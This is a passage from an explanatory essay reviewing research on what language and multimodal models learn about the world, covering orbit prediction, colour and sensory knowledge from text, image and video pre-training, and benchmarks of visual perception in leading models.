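Simulations offer as much data as anyone wants and contain no leaks from the future. Mullainathan and colleagues' orbit model, which arrived at different wrong laws of gravity for different planetary systems, appears in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The model learned to predict where planets would go next, and did so very accurately. The researchers then trained it briefly on a new task, estimating the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its estimates. None of the resulting formulas matched Newton's,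 which is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

A model can predict orbits well without Newton's law of gravity. A planet keeps following nearly the same ellipse, so the model can extend the curve without working out any masses or forces. Kepler described the ellipses almost eighty years before Newton published an explanation for them. Once a model can extend an ellipse accurately, finding Newton's law would improve its predictions very little. Training more strongly favored the discovery that City 50337 was Paris, because that fact made every training statement easier to predict.

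The experiment therefore shows that a model can predict accurately without having found the underlying law. It is weaker evidence about a system that can propose a formula, run a program to test it on unfamiliar planets and discard it if it fails. Such testing would favor one law that works everywhere over many that each work in one place.

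## What images, video and sound add to what a model knows

Text can describe a planet's orbit completely, using numbers, but the look of velvet only in part. To measure how much perceptual knowledge a model gets from text, researchers have compared models' answers with human perception and trained similar models with and without pictures.

### Colour from text alone

Colour is a convenient test because scientists can measure how different two colours look. In the CIELAB system, every colour has three coordinates: L for lightness, a for its position between green and red, and b for its position between blue and yellow. The difference between two colours is roughly the distance between their points:

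√((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared this map with what text-only language models had learned about colour words. According to RWS's *Two Shades of Color Analysis in Language Models*, the researchers placed 330 colour chips, labelled with 18 colour names, on the map and checked whether the models arranged the names in a similar way. The arrangements were fairly similar, so the models had learned something about which colours look alike without ever processing an image.

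Abdou and colleagues thought a complete match was unlikely because perception is only one of many influences on how people use colour words. For example, people write about green politics and red tape as well as things that are green or red.

RWS contrasts this result with work by Paik and colleagues, also from 2021, which suggested that text-only models do not represent the colours that objects really have. Both findings can be right, because knowing that yellow is closer to orange than to blue does not tell anyone what colour a banana is, and writers rarely mention a banana's colour, since their readers already know it. The models were much weaker than today's, so current models may not have the same trouble with the colours of objects.

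Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, studied how much help a text-only model needs to connect its words to something outside language. Their model learned the concepts in its examples and also got several others right. For instance, a model shown a few examples of what "left" means might then use "right" correctly. They suggest that large text-only models may already have enough structure for a little data to connect them to the world. Louwerse's experiment with pleasant and unpleasant words is consistent with this, since three labelled words were enough to sort most of the others.

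People born blind are the obvious human comparison. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with little or no sight represent colour concepts, and respond to them, much as sighted people do. Language can therefore pass on a good deal of what sighted people know about colour, though it does not enable a blind person to pick the red shirt out of a pile. The comparison with models is imperfect because blind people's other senses provide related information. They can feel, for example, that a dark jacket gets hotter in the sun than a pale one.

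### Ratings of smell, taste and movement

Xu and colleagues asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Thousands of people had rated the words in two earlier surveys, and the models got matching instructions. Seven scales covered general features, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six measured how much people experience it through a particular sense, counting sensations inside the body as a sense. The other five measured how much people experience it through actions with a part of the body, such as the hands or the mouth.

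People do not agree perfectly about how much a flower involves smell, so the researchers first measured how well individuals agreed with one another. They then checked whether a model agreed with individuals clearly less well than that. The table gives the number of scales on which it did not, which counts as matching people:

| Model | Training data | General features | Senses | Body movements |
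|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

The text-only models fell short on every scale for the senses and for movement. GPT-4 did much better, and it tended to improve most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale relates to vision explains about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26% of the variation between PaLM and Gemini.

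Images may not be the main reason for GPT-4's success. It differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and Gemini had also trained on images but didn't match people on any of the sensory scales. GPT-4 also did much better than GPT-3.5 on taste, which is hard to learn from pictures. The gap between the model's agreement with people and people's agreement with one another fell from 2.79 standard deviations to 0.05.

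The scales are also an indirect test of perceptual knowledge. A model has to rate how much people experience a flower by smelling it, which it could learn from the many sentences about the scent of flowers, but it does not have to recognise a rose by its scent. Some of the older models' failures were therefore probably failures to learn information that was in the text.

Newer models still differ from people when they have to come up with associations themselves. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychology experiments with 21 models, asking them to list the properties of concepts. It found a large and consistent gap between models and people in how they tie abstract concepts to bodily experience and emotion. It seems to be easier for a model to rate a word like "justice" as people do than to produce the same associations.

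### Reading as preparation for seeing

Text can also prepare a model to learn from pictures. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) pre-trained language models on different kinds of text, attached a vision encoder to each and gave them all the same further training on images. The models differed only in their pre-training text, so any difference in how well they answered questions about pictures had to come from that text.

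Most of these models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens. Text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, helped the most, and more of it kept helping until it made up about three-quarters of the total. Descriptions of how things look were also necessary, but a small amount was enough. The best mixture contained about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description. The mixture did not matter a great deal, however, since average scores in this comparison ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%.

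Code prepares a model for pictures better than descriptions of pictures do. Han and colleagues explain this by separating two abilities, perceiving what is in a picture and reasoning about it. Finding the highest bar in a chart and subtracting the lowest takes both. More reasoning text improved reasoning about pictures by similar amounts with three different vision encoders. Perception varied with the encoder and depended more on the later training with images. When the researchers removed the perception exercises from that training, the models' performance fell most on reading text and charts and on general questions about pictures.

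So reasoning carried over from text, while visual perception depended more on visual training. Text also helped perception somewhat. Models trained on ordinary web pages were the best at telling whether a small or medium-sized object was in a picture, possibly because web pages cover so many different things, including minor details of a scene.

Text-only models can also write programs that draw recognisable scenes. Han and colleagues cite earlier work that used such drawings to train vision models, which then worked on real photographs. A model can evidently learn from text roughly where the parts of a bicycle go.

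Scores on questions about pictures can overstate how well a model interprets images. Han and colleagues found that models can answer some of these questions from language alone. A model asked for the colour of a banana in a photograph can answer "yellow" without using the photograph, and it will usually be right.

### Adding pictures to a fixed amount of text

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how including images from the start of training affects what a model knows, which attaching an encoder to a finished language model cannot show. The study trained models of six sizes, each on the same 250 billion tokens of text. Some models trained only on that text, while others also trained on 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text.

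The pictures made little difference to scores on most text tests. The largest models, which use 3 billion parameters for each token, averaged 44.8% across 16 tests when trained on text alone and 46.0% when trained with the most multimodal data. Recall of facts rose only slightly, from 56.1% to 57.9% on one set of trivia questions and from 22.7% to 23.6% on another. This is unsurprising, because photographs rarely show who wrote a novel or when a treaty took effect.

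Spatial reasoning improved more, even in questions that contained no pictures. SpatialEval includes questions about mazes and maps that the model receives entirely as text. These are the overall scores on its text version:

| Parameters used per token | Text only | Text and 75 billion multimodal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| 128 million | 27.9% | 30.2% |
| 340 million | 26.4% | 32.4% |
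| 590 million | 29.9% | 38.9% |
| 874 million | 32.7% | 33.1% |
| 3 billion | 36.0% | 41.4% |

Wu and colleagues report that the benefit on maze and map questions grew with model size. The overall scores are less consistent, with the largest gain at 590 million parameters and almost none at 874 million. They also fluctuate during training. The largest text-only model scored 40.3% after training on 225 billion tokens but 36.0% at the end, so the final difference of 5.5 points may exaggerate the benefit.

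The gain is still plausible. A photograph of a room shows which objects are next to, behind or above others, and writers leave most of this out. Wu and colleagues think the models learned spatial relations from pictures and could apply them to text because the same parameters handle both. However, the pictures came with captions and articles, so the models were also trained on more text. Training another model on that text without the pictures would show how much of the gain came from the words.

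Wu and colleagues also estimated what the pictures cost. To predict text as well as a text-only model, a model needed about 4.7% more computation in total when it had one multimodal token for every ten of text. The figure was 9.8% with two and 16.9% with three. These increases are smaller than the extra data would suggest. In the last case, the model needed only 0.899 times as much computation on text, plus 30% of that amount for the multimodal data:

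0.899 + 0.3 × 0.899 ≈ 1.169

The models therefore learned a little from the multimodal data that helped them predict text, but using it saved about 10% of the original computation and added about 27%. The researchers estimated these figures by fitting curves to many training runs, assuming that the curves for all the mixtures have the same basic shape.

*Beyond Language Modeling*, which LeCun co-wrote, found a similar imbalance with a different method, in which the model learns to produce images as well as text. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved the generated images, but adding visual data barely changed how well the model predicted text. Uncaptioned video did not hurt text prediction, and it slightly improved prediction of ordinary web text compared with training on text alone. Captioned images made text prediction slightly worse, probably because captions read differently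 from other writing and not because of the images themselves.

The imbalance makes sense because a model has to understand the request "a red cup to the left of a blue plate" before it can draw the scene, but it can predict most sentences on the web without having seen anything. An average over web text could also hide a real improvement in a narrow skill, such as the spatial reasoning that Wu and colleagues tested.

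Training on other kinds of data also made models better at answering questions about pictures. Training on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images worked better than training on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

### What a model learns by watching video

*Beyond Language Modeling* tests LeCun's idea that a system could learn how the physical world behaves by predicting what it will see next. The test used recordings from robots that drive around. The model received four frames from a robot's camera and a text description of a movement, such as how far the robot moved and turned, and had to generate the next view.

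The researchers then used these predictions to plan routes. Given a picture of the destination, the program used the model to predict where each of 120 possible sequences of movements would lead, and favoured those that ended with a view most like the picture. The researchers scored the chosen route by its distance from the one the robot had actually taken.

Doubling the robot data from 50 to 100 billion tokens improved the routes somewhat. Adding 50 billion tokens of other material instead helped more, and ordinary video helped the most. In a second experiment with a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, the model did nearly as well with only 1% robot data as with much more. It could also follow instructions unlike any in the robot data, such as "get out of the shadow!"

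This is good evidence that a model can learn from ordinary video how a view changes as the viewer moves, and then need relatively little practice to connect those changes to its own actions. This matters to whether an AI system must act to learn about the world, since most of the useful experience came from watching. But 1% of 200 billion tokens is still 2 billion, and the experiment did not show that the model could work without them.

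It is much weaker evidence about physics in general. To predict the view from a moving robot, a model mainly needs to know that near things shift more than distant ones and that objects can hide what is behind them. It doesn't need to know what happens when a baby drops a toy, and it could learn little about that from the training videos anyway, because the researchers sampled them at one frame per second. A toy that falls one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, so many falls would happen entirely between two frames.

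### The same fact read, heard and seen

Pictures and sound can improve a model's recall of facts even when they contain no new information. In *Multimodal View Training*, Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions and answers about invented authors. They presented each question as text, as synthetic speech of that text, and as an image of it in print, with the same correct answer each time. They then tested the models on reworded questions in text only.

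A model trained on text alone scored 42.3%, measured by how much of the correct answer's wording it reproduced. Training on all three forms raised the score to 50.7%, and putting more weight on whichever form was hardest for the model raised it to 57.5%, which is 15.2 points above text alone.

Their explanation resembles the one for why models learned Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies better from several versions. A model trained on the question "Where was Mira born?" learns partly to connect Mira with the right place and partly to connect the answer with the question's exact wording or form. Text, a speech recording and a printed page have different superficial features, so the easiest change to the model that works for all three relies more on the fact they share.

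In a simplified mathematical version, the share of the improvement that carries over to a reworded question is

ν = 1 − (1 − ρ) / (1 + Π)

Here ρ is the share of the superficial text cues that survive the rewording, and Π is a quantity that never falls when another form is added to the training. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and each form adds 1 to Π because its superficial cues are equally strong and unrelated to the others. Then 60% of the improvement carries over with text alone, and 80% with all three forms.

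Any gain from training a model on a synthetic voice reading a text, or on a picture of its words, comes entirely from the form of the data. The data-processing inequality implies that neither can add information about the author beyond what the text contains.

Rewording the text in this experiment, without adding speech or images, raised the score from 42.3% to 54.6%, which is most of the gain from using the three forms. Combining the two methods raised it to 73.9%, so each adds something to the other. But to learn what rain on a roof sounds like, a model would need recordings of rain, not just a computer reading facts aloud.

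### How reliably the leading models see

The leading models of late 2026 have trained on large numbers of images, but they still misread pictures in ways that most people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 short questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

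The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Across all the models, mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects, at 23%. More than half of the miscounts were close to the right number. Models often had trouble with objects that partly hide one another, such as keys on a ring.

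The figure of 73% depends on the choice of questions. About 58% of them included a picture, so wrong answers were roughly twice as common on picture questions as on the rest. While writing the test, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the results are weak evidence of how often models misread pictures in everyday use. Another language model, Claude Fable 5.2, classified the mistakes, though a second model attributed nearly the same share of them to perception.

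People and models did worst on different kinds of questions. Among the questions Kelly and colleagues first considered, people did best on the visual ones, with 84% right, and worst on mathematics and following procedures, with 76%. Models did best on mathematics and procedures, with 98%, and worst on vision, with 83%. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable, not the scores. Even on the questions kept for the final test, which at least three of four people had solved, individuals were right 91% of the time.

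The weakness is clearer when a model has to be right every time. The questions come in groups of four similar ones. For the strictest score, a model attempts each question four times, and a group counts only if all 16 answers are correct. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 98% on the mathematics and procedures groups and 90% on the vision groups. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 98% and 70%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83% and 62%.

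GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining mistakes were mostly repeated failures on the same few questions, and it answered the others correctly nearly every time. It was right in 97.8% of single attempts. If its mistakes had been random, it would have got all 16 attempts right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70), but it did so 92.4% of the time. Other models made more random mistakes, which accounted for about half of their shortfall on average.

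*HumanSightBench* (2026) suggests that the problem is widespread. It tests 21 visual abilities, and every model it tested failed on the same 61.8% of the counting questions and 37.2% of the questions about reading text in images. GPT-6 Astra was the best model on 11 of the abilities, but no model was best on all of them. Failures that all the models share more likely reflect something common to how developers build and train them than a quirk of one company's data.

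The training objective could be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues' models learned only to predict text, and few captions give the number of keys on a ring. Training their largest models on more pictures, with 75 billion multimodal tokens instead of 25 billion, raised the score from 17% to 34% on one counting test but only from 4% to 8% on another.

Longer reasoning does not help much either. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the effort setting of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strictest score dropped by 42 points on mathematics and procedures but by only 3 on vision. A model that reasons for longer can correct a mistake in arithmetic because the numbers are still in its context. But if its first layers turn a picture of seven overlapping keys into embeddings that don't distinguish seven keys from eight, further reasoning cannot recover the difference.
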